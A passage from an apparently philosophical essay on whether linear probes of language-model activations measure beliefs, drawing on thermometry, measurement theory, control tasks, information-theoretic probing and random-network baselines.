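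Another reply on behalf of constructive empiricism is that observing with an instrument requires more theory than observing with the naked eye. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Martin Kusch argues that naked-eye observation requires one kind of theory, about eyes, while observation with an instrument requires at least two, because we also need a theory of the instrument. A researcher who claims to observe belief with a probe needs a theory of eyes, a theory of the computer and its screen, and an account of how the direction w relates to belief. The first two are well established, but the third is unfinished. Votsis's standard would let her do without a finished account if the probe's record were good enough, and I suspect most working scientists would agree with him about microscopes. For probes, though, the record is short, and the penguin case already counts against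 it.

### Scores that nobody reads

Many deployed probes write their scores to a log that nobody reads. Both Muller and van Fraassen define observability by what a person would see if she were suitably placed, so an unread score can still be observable. But a person looking at the disk that stores the log would not see the score. The apparatus therefore has to include a screen on which someone could open the log, even if the screen goes unused for years. Muller's definition of measuring allows this, since it requires only that the apparatus "registers or displays" the value.

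If the system deletes each score after using it, a screen can't make the score readable, but its effect may still be visible. When a high score makes the system refuse a request, the user can see the refusal and infer that the score was above the threshold, though not by how much. This works only if the model never refuses for other reasons, because otherwise a refusal could also occur with a low score.

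Under the European Union's 2014 directive, even a smart meter that the supplier reads remotely must have a display that the customer can read without tools, and the bill is based on that display's reading. *Directive (EU) 2026/706 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) relaxes this rule for gas and electricity meters, with national measures applying from October 2028. A remote display will then be enough, provided that the result is traceable to the meter and security measures provide evidence of any tampering. A probe's log could meet a comparable standard if each score came with a record of the input, the layer and the probe version, and if nobody could alter the log unnoticed.

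### Scores that arrive as another model's summary

An auditor with a million probe scores may never look at them, and instead read a second language model's summary, such as "Some conversations showed signs of deception." She can see these words, but they may not correspond to the scores. The summarizing model might use the same phrase for scores of 0.55 and 0.82, or different phrases for the same score on different days. Muller says pencil and paper can be used to report the outcome of a measurement without being a measurement apparatus, and the summary seems to be this kind of report.

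Churchland imagined humanoids born with electron microscopes attached to their left eyes, and asked whether viruses would be observable for them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, van Fraassen answered that it depends on whether we accept the humanoids as members of our community. If we don't, they are only reliable indicators of whatever a human using an electron microscope reliably indicates. This suggests that he would treat the summarizing model as at best a reliable indicator of the scores, and the auditor would need evidence that it was reliable.

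Votsis is more permissive and allows communities with artificial members. He holds that whatever one member can register with a suitable detector is observable for all of them, as distant galaxies are for people who will never operate the James Webb Space Telescope. But admitting the summarizing model to the community wouldn't make its summaries accurate. If the auditor relies on the summaries alone, her detector is the probe and the summarizing model together, and it has to produce similar words for similar states and different words for different ones. She can test this by giving the summarizing model logs whose scores she has already read. Linking each claim in the summary to the scores behind it would also let her check the claims that matter most.

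### Invisible activations

M1 applies to the apparatus, so the thing measured need not be visible. Muller's examples of things we measure include the mass of a positron, a particle invisible to the naked eye. The invisibility of activations is therefore no objection to probes.

Activations are unusually convenient to measure in one respect, because a researcher can copy them exactly, as often as she likes, without disturbing them. In standard quantum mechanics, by contrast, Muller explains that a measurement doesn't generally reveal a property the system already had, and that the system's state changes when the measurement ends.

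An exact copy of an activation is no easier to interpret than the original, but it removes one source of doubt. If two truth probes give different scores for the same stored activation, the difference must come from the probes, whereas two thermometers may give different readings for a cup of tea because the tea cooled in between.

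## From the reading to the model's state

A researcher can copy an activation exactly and get a probe reading of 0.82, but she still has to infer what the reading means about the model. This doesn't disqualify the probe as an instrument, because thermometer readings require inference too. For a long time, people could check thermometers only against other thermometers and their own sense of hot and cold.

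### How readings came to count as temperature

Suppose a craftsman makes two thermometers with different fluids. He marks each one 0 in melting ice and 100 in boiling water, and divides the length between the marks into a hundred equal parts. In a bath of warm water, one reads 50 and the other 46. They disagree because one fluid does more of its expanding at lower temperatures than the other. To find out which fluid expands evenly, he would need to know the bath's true temperature, which he can only measure with a thermometer.

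A theory of heat can't settle which thermometer fluid expands more evenly, because no one can apply a law about temperature to a real bath until they have chosen a way to measure temperature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that van Fraassen calls this the problem of coordination. The physicist Ernst Mach concluded in 1896 that there is no fact about which fluid expands more evenly. He thought that "equal intervals of temperature" has no definite meaning until people agree on a standard fluid, and that their choice is a convention.

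Scientists chose their temperature standards for empirical reasons and later replaced them with ones they judged more accurate, although Mach's answer makes the choice look arbitrary and permanent. The philosopher Hasok Chang describes this history as a series of corrections. People started with crude ways of ordering things from cold to hot. Thermoscopes, which show changes in warmth without a numerical scale, and later thermometers made the idea of temperature more precise. Scientists used the better readings to test their theories more sharply, and the improved theories helped them build more stable instruments. Nobody started from an independently verified temperature, but scientists could use each new instrument to correct the ideas that had led to it.

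Larroulet Philippi, in *Is Quantitative Measurement in the Human Sciences Doomed?*, lists the steps that gradually gave scientists confidence in the thermometer, none of which was enough to justify it alone. They proposed relations between temperature and other quantities. They protected their instruments from disturbances such as changes in air pressure and differences between flasks. Then they used the readings to make predictions, which were approximately right.

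Having several kinds of instrument also helps when a particular test seems circular. A scientist who uses a mercury thermometer to test whether objects expand when heated seems to assume the answer, because the thermometer works by expansion. The historian of physics Allan Franklin and his co-authors reply that she can first calibrate it against a constant-volume gas thermometer, which doesn't rely on expansion.

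Probes for belief are at a much earlier stage. Judging from a model's answers that it accepts one statement and rejects another is the closest equivalent to feeling that one bath is warmer than another. The craftsman's problem also applies here. Raising the sum w · h + b from 0 to 1.5, its value in the earlier worked example, raises the score from 0.50 to 0.82, but raising it by another 1.5 raises the score only to 0.95. If a model's confidence comes in degrees, nobody has a theory that would tell us whether equal steps of confidence correspond to equal steps in the sum, in the score, or in neither.

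Psychologists have a similar dispute about depression scales and happiness surveys. Some find thermometry encouraging because, they argue, no quantity in the history of science started out with a proper scale. Joel Michell, a critic of psychological measurement, replies that temperature turned out to be a quantity, but other things that come in degrees may not be. Larroulet Philippi thinks Michell's argument gives the optimists no good reason to give up, but that they still have a lot to prove. That seems a fair view of probes too. Thermometry shows that scientists can come to trust an instrument they couldn't check independently at first, but it isn't evidence that any particular probe will turn out to be trustworthy.

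### Three accounts of measurement

Philosophers disagree about what the craftsman's two readings measure. Operationalists hold that measurement procedures define the concepts they measure. On a strict version of this view, temperature by one fluid and temperature by the other are different concepts, so readings of 50 and 46 don't conflict. Each reading is also the value by definition, so there is nothing to infer from it.

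Realists hold that the bath has a temperature whether or not anybody measures it, and that a reading estimates that temperature. They point out that scientists try to reduce measurement errors, which makes little sense if there is no true value. Realism also explains why different procedures often give similar results, since they respond to the same fact. On this view, an ammeter is reliable because the current moves the needle, and a different current would have moved it by a different amount.

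Under the psychologist Denny Borsboom's realist standard, a psychological test is valid for an attribute if and only if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's results. By that standard, a belief probe is invalid if language models have no beliefs, however useful its scores are.

A third group of accounts is called model-based, where "model" means a simplified description of the measuring process, not a language model. Their central distinction is between readings and outcomes. For example, the digits on a scale's display are a reading, and "the mass is 20 ± 1 grams, with a probability of 68%" is an outcome.

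A steel ruler that is accurate at 20°C is longer by about 0.12 millimeters per meter at 30°C, so its marks are too far apart. If the edge of a table lines up with the 2,000.0 millimeter mark, the table is about 2,000.2 millimeters long. Someone who didn't know the ruler was warm would take the same reading and report a different outcome. To get from the reading to the length, we need an equation for how steel expands, an estimate of the ruler's temperature and an assumption that nothing else has distorted it.

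According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, supporters of these accounts require two things of such inferences. First, the assumptions must fit what else we know about the quantity, which helps ensure that we are measuring the intended one. Second, outcomes from different instruments and environments must agree, which helps ensure that they reflect the object and not a quirk of one device. For probes, the second requirement includes measurement stability, which means that equally acceptable trained versions of a probe agree.

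If the model-based accounts are right, every measurement involves inference, even one made with a ruler, so a probe isn't disqualified just because its reading requires further inference. But just as someone using a steel ruler can justify her inference by citing how steel expands with temperature, a researcher using a truth probe needs comparable justification for each inference from the reading to the model's state.

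### From a score to a belief, step by step

Suppose the researcher wants to go from the score of 0.82 for "Paris is the capital of France" to the outcome that the language model believes it. She needs four steps, and each depends on an assumption:

| From | To | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Position along w | The software read the right layer and token and applied the right weights |
| Position along w | Decodable information about truth | Position separates true from false statements of this kind, and it does so because of their truth |
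| Decodable information | Representation of truth | The network uses the information, and uses it as information about truth |
| Representation of truth | Belief | The representation carries the model's own view of the statement |

Programmers routinely check assumptions like the first one. A mistake is possible but easy to find, for example by computing the score by hand for one stored activation.

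She relies on held-out accuracy for the second step, but it supports that step only if the Paris sentence resembles the test sentences in the ways that affect the probe's accuracy. The truth probes' failure on negated sentences shows that a difference that affects accuracy can be small and easy to miss.

The third step requires a different kind of evidence. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use the example of a probe that predicts from one layer's activations whether a language model will refuse a request. They say this would show that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the model represents refusal there. The correlation can't by itself show that changing the activation would change the refusal, because an earlier layer could encode some other concept that affects both. They also cite cases in which a probe was highly accurate but pushing activations along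 the probe's direction didn't reliably change what the model did. Jacqueline Harding's conditions for representation are meant to close this gap between decoding and representation. They require that activations carry information about a property, that the model use that information, and that the activations can misrepresent the property.

The fourth step, which is easy to overlook, is to assume that the probe found the model's own view, if it has one, rather than its view of what some speaker would say. A language model that continues a detective story may need to keep track of what the detective thinks, what the murderer wants him to think and what actually happened. The model could represent and use each of these, and each representation could classify simple statements about Paris correctly. Herrmann and Levinstein's requirements for belief are meant to support a step of this kind.

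Doubts about the steps compound. Suppose she is 99% confident in the first assumption, 95% confident in the second if the first holds, 60% in the third if the first two hold, and 50% in the fourth if the first three hold. Her confidence that all four hold is then 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.60 × 0.50, or about 28%. These numbers are invented, but she would have to multiply her confidences in this way whatever their values. Becoming certain of the first two assumptions would raise the result only to 30%, so better software and a larger test set would hardly help her.

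The conclusion could be true even if the inference from the probe's reading fails. If language models believe anything, a capable one probably believes that Paris is the capital of France, and the researcher would have guessed so without a probe. Easy statements are therefore weak evidence that a probe measures belief. The probe's value depends on cases where she doesn't already know what the model believes.

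### Labels that describe the sentence

The training labels make the last step harder because they describe the sentences, not the model. Researchers usually test the probe with the same labels, so high accuracy shows that its scores agree with the facts about Paris and penguins, but not whether they agree with the model's beliefs.

Imagine 1,000 statements. The model has the right belief about 900 of them and is sincerely mistaken about the other 100. One probe follows the truth perfectly, and another follows the model's beliefs perfectly. Tested against truth labels, they do as follows:

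| Probe | Accuracy against truth labels | Accuracy against the model's beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the truth | 100% | 90% |
| Follows the model's beliefs | 90% | 100% |

If one probe tracks the truth and another tracks the model's beliefs, some of which are false, a researcher who picks the probe with the higher held-out accuracy will pick the wrong one for measuring belief. A probe could be more accurate than the model's beliefs, even though it sees only the model's activations, because an activation could contain evidence that the model doesn't act on. Similarly, a person's notes may contain a clue she failed to notice. Real probes presumably fall somewhere between tracking the truth and tracking the model's beliefs.

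The mistake would matter most to an auditor who is looking for lies. Suppose the model sincerely but wrongly says that a certain bridge opened in 1931. The probe that follows the truth gives the claim a low score. If the auditor reads low scores as disbelief, she will take this and every other honest mistake for a lie.

A researcher can't distinguish a probe for truth from a probe for belief by testing only on statements that the model surely gets right, because truth and belief agree there and both probes score 100%. Joshi and colleagues have a good comparison for this situation. Two iron filings, one magnetized and one not, look, weigh and feel the same, and only a magnet shows the difference. To tell the probes apart, the researcher needs statements about which the model is wrong, and some way of knowing that it is wrong and not lying.

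The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related limit on comparing measurement with communication. An engineer testing a telephone line can know the exact message before she sends it and compare it with what arrives. But measurement theorist Luca Mari warns that nobody can know an object's state with arbitrary precision except by measuring it. Testing a probe with truth labels resembles testing the telephone line. The researcher knows whether a sentence is true, runs it through the language model and checks whether the probe can recover its truth value. The result shows her something about what information passes through the model, but little about how the model interprets that information.

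None of this is a problem if the probe is meant to measure what information about the input can be decoded. The labels for a part-of-speech probe describe words, which is appropriate for testing whether a layer contains information about parts of speech. If the claim is about the model, the labels should describe the model, as they do for the probe that detects reliance on planted hints.

Nobody can produce labels for belief so directly. The researcher could use the model's consistent answers, but she may have wanted a probe because models don't always say what they believe. Like the early thermometer makers, she has to begin with a rough indicator, such as the model's answers when it has no reason to lie, and then look for cases where the probe shows that the indicator is wrong.

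A researcher could use a theory of what belief in a language model would be to decide where to look for it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Anna Alexandrova complains that people who design happiness questionnaires often rely on their respondents' everyday ideas instead of a theory of happiness. She thinks this turns checking a questionnaire into a narrow technical exercise. Training a belief probe on a list of true and false sentences carries the same risk, because researchers can do it without saying what belief is.

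### Instruments that learn from examples

The craftsman chose how to mark his thermometers, but a researcher leaves the weights of a probe to training. Žliobaitė (2025), in *AI in Science*, argues that this changes what a measurement is. She discusses scientific instruments, such as systems that infer physical properties from images, but not probes.

In the traditional picture that Žliobaitė starts from, an instrument converts what it detects into a value by a fixed rule that has a physical justification. The scientist calibrates the instrument and only afterwards reasons about what the values mean. In an instrument that learns, the rule comes from the training data, the loss function (the penalty that training tries to reduce) and the network's design. Assumptions that a scientist would once have made openly after taking a reading are now built into the instrument beforehand.

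Žliobaitė says the resulting uncertainty is mostly "epistemic," meaning it comes from incomplete knowledge of how the instrument works rather than from chance variation in the thing measured. Taking more readings reduces the effects of chance, but it won't reveal that the training data were unsuitable. Traditionally, uncertainty limits what a scientist may conclude from a measurement. She argues that with a learned instrument, it also affects whether the output counts as a measurement of the intended quantity at all.

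Much of this applies to probes. The list of labeled statements is part of the instrument, since a different list would have produced different weights and perhaps a different magnitude. Žliobaitė warns that readings may keep "an appearance of reliability" when someone uses an instrument on new kinds of data, which describes a truth probe that confidently scores a negated sentence. She also warns about combining several sources of doubt into one number. A probe score of 0.55 could mean that the statement is doubtful, that the probe is poor or that the sentence is unlike anything in the training data.

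Žliobaitė's point about the makers and users of instruments applies to deployed probes. A hospital may use image software without access to its training data or a systematic account of where it fails. Similarly, an auditor who receives a probe labeled "deception" from another team without its training examples can't tell which assumptions she accepts by using it. Žliobaitė insists that people remain responsible for endorsing the result, and that treating a performance figure as a judgment only hides who made the judgment.

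Žliobaitė's worry about opacity applies less well to linear probes, because anyone can check how a probe turned an activation into a score. We still lack an explanation of how belief would move the activation along w, but choosing the weights by hand wouldn't provide one. Measurements are also easier to repeat. Žliobaitė notes that two instruments with the same specification may differ in their training data or later updates, but researchers who share a probe's weights and a stored activation will get the same score down to rounding.

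Her contrast with older instruments is perhaps also too sharp. If the model-based accounts are right, measurement has always involved inference, as the warm steel ruler shows. But a learned instrument can be built without anyone writing down its assumptions. The ruler's user can look up how much steel expands and correct for it, while a researcher who happened to train a probe only on short sentences may never think to check whether length affects the score.

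The labels used to train a truth probe describe whether statements are true, but the probe is supposed to measure the model's internal state. This is a problem that the instruments Žliobaitė has in mind don't have. When doctors label medical images to train a diagnostic system, their labels describe the patients, who are what the system is supposed to measure.

### Whether to believe in the state behind the score

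A researcher who finds the four steps too uncertain could try to avoid them by defining the state in terms of the probe, so that "the model believes the statement" means only that the probe's score is above 0.5. This is operationalism, which makes every procedure automatically reliable. The truth probes that failed on "Penguins cannot fly" would have made no mistakes about belief, because whatever they reported would be what the model believed. If a retrained probe gave the Paris sentence 0.45, it would be measuring a new kind of belief, so its score couldn't contradict the first probe's. Carl Hempel objected to operationalism partly because it multiplies concepts in this way, when science needs a few that apply widely.

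A moderate operationalist can reply that a definition is only a starting point. The psychologist S. S. Stevens treated his operational definitions as open to improvement after new discoveries. That seems a sensible way to use a working definition of belief. But if a discovery can show that the definition was poor, then the definition was meant to capture something separate from it, and the researcher is again making inferences about that thing.

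She could instead use the score for prediction and make no claims about states. Philosophers call this position instrumentalism, and Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) defend a version of it with an experiment in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* They trained 270 small networks to accept or reject strings of brackets. A network could reach perfect accuracy in training with either of two rules. One rule requires equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the other also requires proper nesting, so that no bracket closes before it opens. Both rules worked because training included no strings like ")(", which satisfy only the first.

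Li and colleagues then looked at attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. In some networks, certain heads tracked nesting on ordinary strings. These networks usually followed the nesting rule on the new strings too, so the researchers could use the heads to predict behavior they had not yet observed. But disabling the heads showed that some types had made the networks less likely to follow the rule. In a second experiment, with 79 networks that turned English statements into questions, disabling the corresponding heads did not change behavior on new sentences.

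This is good evidence for the instrumentalist, because the predictions succeeded even though the obvious causal explanation, that the heads carried out the nesting rule, was wrong.

An instrumentalist has difficulty knowing when the predictions will stop working. Li and colleagues established their correlation across a population of similar networks. Without an account of why it holds, a user has little reason to expect it in a network trained differently. Joshi and colleagues make a similar point about interpretability research that is judged by its practical success. They don't reject this approach, but they argue that we need causal assumptions to know when a success should carry over to new conditions. An instrumentalist could test the score again under the new conditions, which works for common behavior but not for a rare and dangerous act that she hopes never to see.

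Realists about representations draw a bolder conclusion from successful prediction. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, adapt the "no miracles" argument, which says that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories weren't at least approximately true. They first apply it to neural networks, whose accurate predictions about new data would be miraculous if nothing inside them corresponded to structure in the world. This gives us reason to think that networks contain real features, the variables with which they compute. They then apply the argument to explanations of how a network works. If an explanation successfully predicts the activations at each layer, and interventions confirm that these activations are representations, it would be a miracle if the explanation were not roughly right.

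Joshi and colleagues don't address this argument directly, but they give grounds for an objection. They hold that evidence usually leaves a class of explanations that fit it equally well, not a single one. Success would then show that some explanation in the class is right, without showing which. The argument must also account for base rates. If only a few of the explanations that researchers propose are correct, many that pass a test will still be wrong, for the same reason that about half of the auditor's alarms were false. Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention that an earlier formal version of the no miracles argument ignored base rates and that a later version corrects this. They also concede that the statistical tests researchers run may be much too weak to support the conclusion.

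Even if the argument succeeds, it gives little support to an ordinary probe. A truth probe predicts one label from one layer, but doesn't explain how the network works or predict activations layer by layer. The first half of the argument may give us reason to think that the network has real features, but not that the direction w is one of them.

Drayson (2025), in *Representations are (still) theoretical posits*, offers a more cautious form of realism. She argues that representations in the brain are theoretical posits, meaning that we accept them because they belong to our best explanation of the evidence, not because we have observed them. She is replying to Thomson and Piccinini, who claimed that neuroscientists routinely observe representations. An electrode in a single neuron measures the neuron's electrical activity. But to say that this activity represents movement to the left, a neuroscientist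 has to apply criteria for what counts as a representation, and those criteria come from theory. Drayson compares this with detecting rain from puddles, which isn't the same as observing the rain.

She doesn't think manipulating neurons avoids the problem. When experimenters stimulated direction-sensitive neurons in monkeys, the monkeys moved their eyes in the corresponding direction more often. Someone who denies that brains contain representations can accept this result and say that the experimenters only manipulated neurons. The experiment doesn't reveal what the activity is about as a further physical property.

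Drayson limits her argument to organisms, but the same reasoning seems to hold for language models. A researcher can record every activation exactly, which is better access than any neuroscientist has, but the recording alone doesn't show what an activation represents. On this view, the state behind the score is a hypothesis. The researcher may accept it to the extent that a theory that includes it explains the evidence better than theories without it.

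A truth probe's score might track how often people assert a statement rather than whether the model believes it. Both explanations predict a high score for "Paris is the capital of France", so a high score there doesn't favor either. "People use only ten percent of their brains" is a better test because it is false but often repeated. If the model consistently denies this statement, a low score is evidence against the frequency explanation. A high score could mean that the probe tracks frequency, or that the model believes the statement and is hiding it. To distinguish these, the researcher would need a model whose belief she already knew.

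## Control tests with random labels, untrained networks and known states

Nobody can be certain what a language model believes, but researchers can test a probe in cases where they know beforehand what it should detect. It should detect nothing when they label the examples by coin toss, and it should detect a particular state in a network they built to have that state. These tests bear on M3, which requires the readings to come from a relevant interaction with the thing measured. If a probe does well when there is nothing to detect, its other successes may also be due to its flexibility.

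### How many labels a linear probe can fit

Suppose a researcher records a model's activations on 200 statements and labels each statement true or false by coin toss. If each activation has 4,096 entries, a linear probe can almost certainly fit all 200 labels.

When activations have two entries, each one is a point on a plane. A linear probe with an offset b draws a straight line and calls everything on one side true. If three points don't all lie on one line, some straight line will separate the true ones from the false ones, whichever labels they have. With four points, some labelings can't be separated this way. For example, if the points form a square with one pair of opposite corners labeled true and the other pair false, no straight line can separate the two pairs. So with two entries, the probe can fit every possible labeling of at most three points.

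A linear probe on activations with 4,096 entries can fit any true/false labeling of up to 4,097 points, provided the points are in general position, which rules out coincidences such as three points on one line. The probe has 4,096 weights and one offset, or 4,097 parameters in total. To fit the labels, w · h + b should be 1 for each activation labeled true and −1 for each one labeled false. With 4,097 activations, this gives 4,097 linear equations in 4,097 unknowns, which have a solution whatever the labels are. Above the limit some labelings become impossible, but the probe can still fit exactly half of all possible labelings of 8,194 such points. Real activations often lie close to a surface with fewer dimensions, so the practical limit may be lower.

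A probe can fit a few hundred training examples perfectly even when their labels are coin tosses, so a perfect training score isn't evidence that the probe has found anything in the model. The same probe would be right about half the time on new statements with new coin tosses, which is why accuracy has to be measured on held-out statements.

However, a probe can score well on held-out sentences even when the labels are arbitrary. Suppose a researcher tosses a coin once for each word and gives every occurrence of that word the same label. A probe that learns these labels from some sentences can apply them to the same words in others.

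### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced a test for this loophole in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They studied part-of-speech probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model, using English text annotated with 45 tags. For their control task, they assigned each distinct word a random tag, with common tags more likely, and used that tag wherever the word occurred. For example, "love" might be tagged as a preposition in every sentence. To do well, a probe must recognize the word from its activation and remember the tag assigned to it. Words that never occurred in training limit the probe's accuracy, because it can only guess their tags.

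Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang compared linear probes with probes that are small neural networks themselves, with a "hidden layer" of intermediate numbers between the activation and the answer:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 numbers | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
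| Hidden layer of 10 numbers | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the largest can also learn nearly all of the meaningless tags. On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a probe of this size did slightly better with random labels (93.0%) than with real ones (92.3%). Dropout, a popular way to restrain a probe by randomly switching off parts of it during training, didn't reliably help.

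The probes also made different mistakes. In names like "Environmental Systems Co.", the large probe often labeled "Systems" as a plural name, which the linear probe seldom did. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the large probe was expressive enough to form this category by combining two separate clues, that the word looks plural and that it belongs to a name. If so, the label reflected a distinction made by the probe itself.

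Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. A linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). This may be because a word's identity, which is a strong clue to its part of speech, is easier to read from the first layer. Hewitt and Liang conclude that a probe is less like Alain and Bengio's thermometer than like a craftsperson, whose results depend on skill as well as materials.

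A probe with high accuracy on a control task can still depend on the model's state. It can give "love" its random tag only if the activation shows that the word is "love", although the probe itself supplies the link from the word to the tag. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that works by prompting the language model reached 74.48% accuracy on random tags, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real ones. This gap, called selectivity, was the smallest among the probes compared, which ranked the probe worst, but another test had given the opposite result. The paper attributes this conflict to the assumption that only the probe could be responsible for success on random labels.

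A control task also tests for only one kind of error, which is a probe memorizing words. Barez and colleagues seem too generous when they describe high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the property. Klein's "service" probes weren't relying on memorized words, so they could easily have passed a control task, even though their scores moved when only the opinion of the food changed.

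Truth probes need a different kind of control task, because researchers usually label whole statements and each statement occurs only once. If they toss a coin to label each statement, held-out accuracy on the control task will always be about 50%, so subtracting it adds no information. Belinkov notes that it is less clear how to apply control tasks to properties of sentences. Researchers would have to randomize labels by something that recurs, such as the subject, tossing one coin for all statements about Paris and another for all statements about penguins. If the probe could learn those labels, it could distinguish subjects, and some of its accuracy on the real labels might come from associating certain subjects with more true statements.

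*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts control tasks in this way. Its probes predict whether transplanting an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only how far along the reasoning was. One control task gives all activations at the same position one random label. Another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. Shuffling preserves each position's success rate, so a probe can still use position to predict the labels, but it can't separate successes from failures at the same position. All 50 main probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, so they were detecting more than position. The average advantage was 0.284 in one language model and 0.263 in another, on a scale where 0.5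 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### The sentence already contains the information

Hewitt and Liang in effect advise researchers to prefer probes that are bad at memorizing. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) question whether memorizing should count against a probe, since people also have to memorize words to know a language. They argue for using the most accurate probe researchers can train, however large it is.

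Their argument treats probing as an estimate of mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If T is a word's tag and R is its activation, then

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the tag beforehand and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the activation. For the English text in their study, H(T) was 3.61 bits. Their best probe on the activations of BERT, a language model from 2018, left 0.23 bits of uncertainty, so they could estimate the mutual information at 3.38 bits. Any real probe falls short of the best possible prediction, which makes the estimate too low, so a better probe always gives a better estimate. On this view it makes no sense to ask whether the representation encodes the tags or the probe has just learned the task.

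Under this definition, however, a network's activations contain exactly as much information about the tags as the sentence does. The network computes its activations from the sentence by a fixed procedure, which can't add information about the tags. No information is lost either if different sentences always produce different activations, which is a mild assumption, because someone with unlimited skill could then work out the sentence from the activations. A researcher with a perfect probe would therefore learn how much an English sentence reveals about its tags, but nothing about BERT.

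The result is worse for truth probes. Anyone who knows some geography can tell from the words "Paris is the capital of France" that the statement is true. A powerful enough probe with enough training data could learn the geography itself and use the activations only to identify the sentence. It would be perfectly accurate on any network whose activations differ from sentence to sentence, including one that encodes no facts about France.

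Pimentel and colleagues also compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word the same list of numbers in every sentence. Since someone could recover the word from BERT's activations, they must contain at least as much information about the tags as fastText's numbers do. Yet the estimates for BERT were higher in only five of eleven languages, and never by more than 9% of the total uncertainty. In the other six they were slightly lower, even though the true amount can't be. The probes were imperfect and had limited training data, so the experiment measured how much information they had managed to extract.

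### How easily a probe can extract it

The usual reply is that a probe should measure how easily the information can be extracted. Pimentel and colleagues accept this as a better aim, but they point out that ease is hard to define and that the number of layers in a probe is not an adequate measure of it.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, offer a definition. They begin with an encrypted message. By the standard measure, it contains everything about the sender's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. For anyone else it is useless. Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a family V of permitted predictors:

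I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

H_V is the smallest average error, in bits, that any predictor in V can achieve, either without X or with it. The difference between these two errors is ordinary mutual information if V contains every possible predictor, and the information that a linear probe can use if V contains only linear probes.

For example, suppose an activation has two entries, each either 1 or −1, and a statement is true when the entries match. All four combinations are equally common. The activation contains one bit about truth, but the linearly usable information is zero. A linear probe can't do better than guessing, because the true cases are at opposite corners of a square and no straight line separates them from the false ones. If the next layer multiplies the two entries, the product is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, so the linearly usable information rises to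 one bit. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses the same definition and makes the same point, that a layer can contain a lot of information but little that is usable. This is why the error of Alain and Bengio's probes could fall in deeper layers although no layer had more information about the picture than the one before.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how easily a probe can learn labels from activations by counting the bits needed to send the labels. In this setup, Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. She sends a small first batch uncompressed. Both of them train the same probe on that batch and use its predictions to shorten the code for the next one, then retrain on everything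 sent so far and continue. If the labels follow a simple pattern in the activations, the probe soon predicts well and the remaining batches take few bits. The total length of the message therefore reflects both how good the probe becomes and how much data it needs to become that good.

Voita and Titov tested description length on Hewitt and Liang's random tags, with a large probe on ELMo's first layer. Accuracy was fairly close, at 97.5% for real tags and 91.9% for random ones, but the real tags took 96 kilobits to send and the random ones 515. A second way of computing the length gave 85 and 470 kilobits. The lengths also stayed stable across ten probe settings, but the accuracies did not. In *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022) propose a related aim of measuring how much of a head start a representation gives a learner. By that measure,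 fastText beat BERT on some tasks.

These definitions answer the objection, but they change what is being measured from the information in a layer to the information a linear probe can use, which depends on both the layer and the family of probes. This is acceptable, since chemists also measure the solubility of salt relative to a solvent, but the reported result should name the probe family, as in "linearly decodable from layer 12".

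### Probing a network that has learned nothing

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis found regions in its brain that appeared to respond to the task. This kind of analysis tests many small regions, and some will appear to respond by chance unless researchers correct for the number of tests.

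Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that research on neural networks has the same problem. Their equivalent of the salmon is a network with the usual structure but random, untrained weights. They cite studies in which several interpretability methods, including probing, gave plausible explanations of such networks. In their own small demonstration, they ran 300 film reviews through BERT with random weights and averaged each review's activations. A simple probe using these averages predicted better than chance whether unseen reviews were positive.

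Their remedy is to change what the probe has to beat. Instead of comparing it with guessing, the researcher trains the same kind of probe on many random versions of the network and computes

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks)

A small p means random networks rarely do as well as the trained one. Méloux and colleagues applied this test to three probing tasks, using 20 random networks for each.

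The first was sentiment in 1,000 sentences from film reviews. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing. No layer differed significantly from the random networks, although the later layers showed a clear upward trend.

The test doesn't reject every result. With 500 sentences labeled for parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers remained significantly better than the random networks, and their margin over those networks was much smaller than their margin over guessing.

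The last task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using the small language model Pythia-160m. Méloux and colleagues kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token before the first layer, and randomized only the layers above them. The embeddings alone predicted location far better than guessing. The trained layers did only slightly better than the random ones, though the difference was statistically clear by the final layers.

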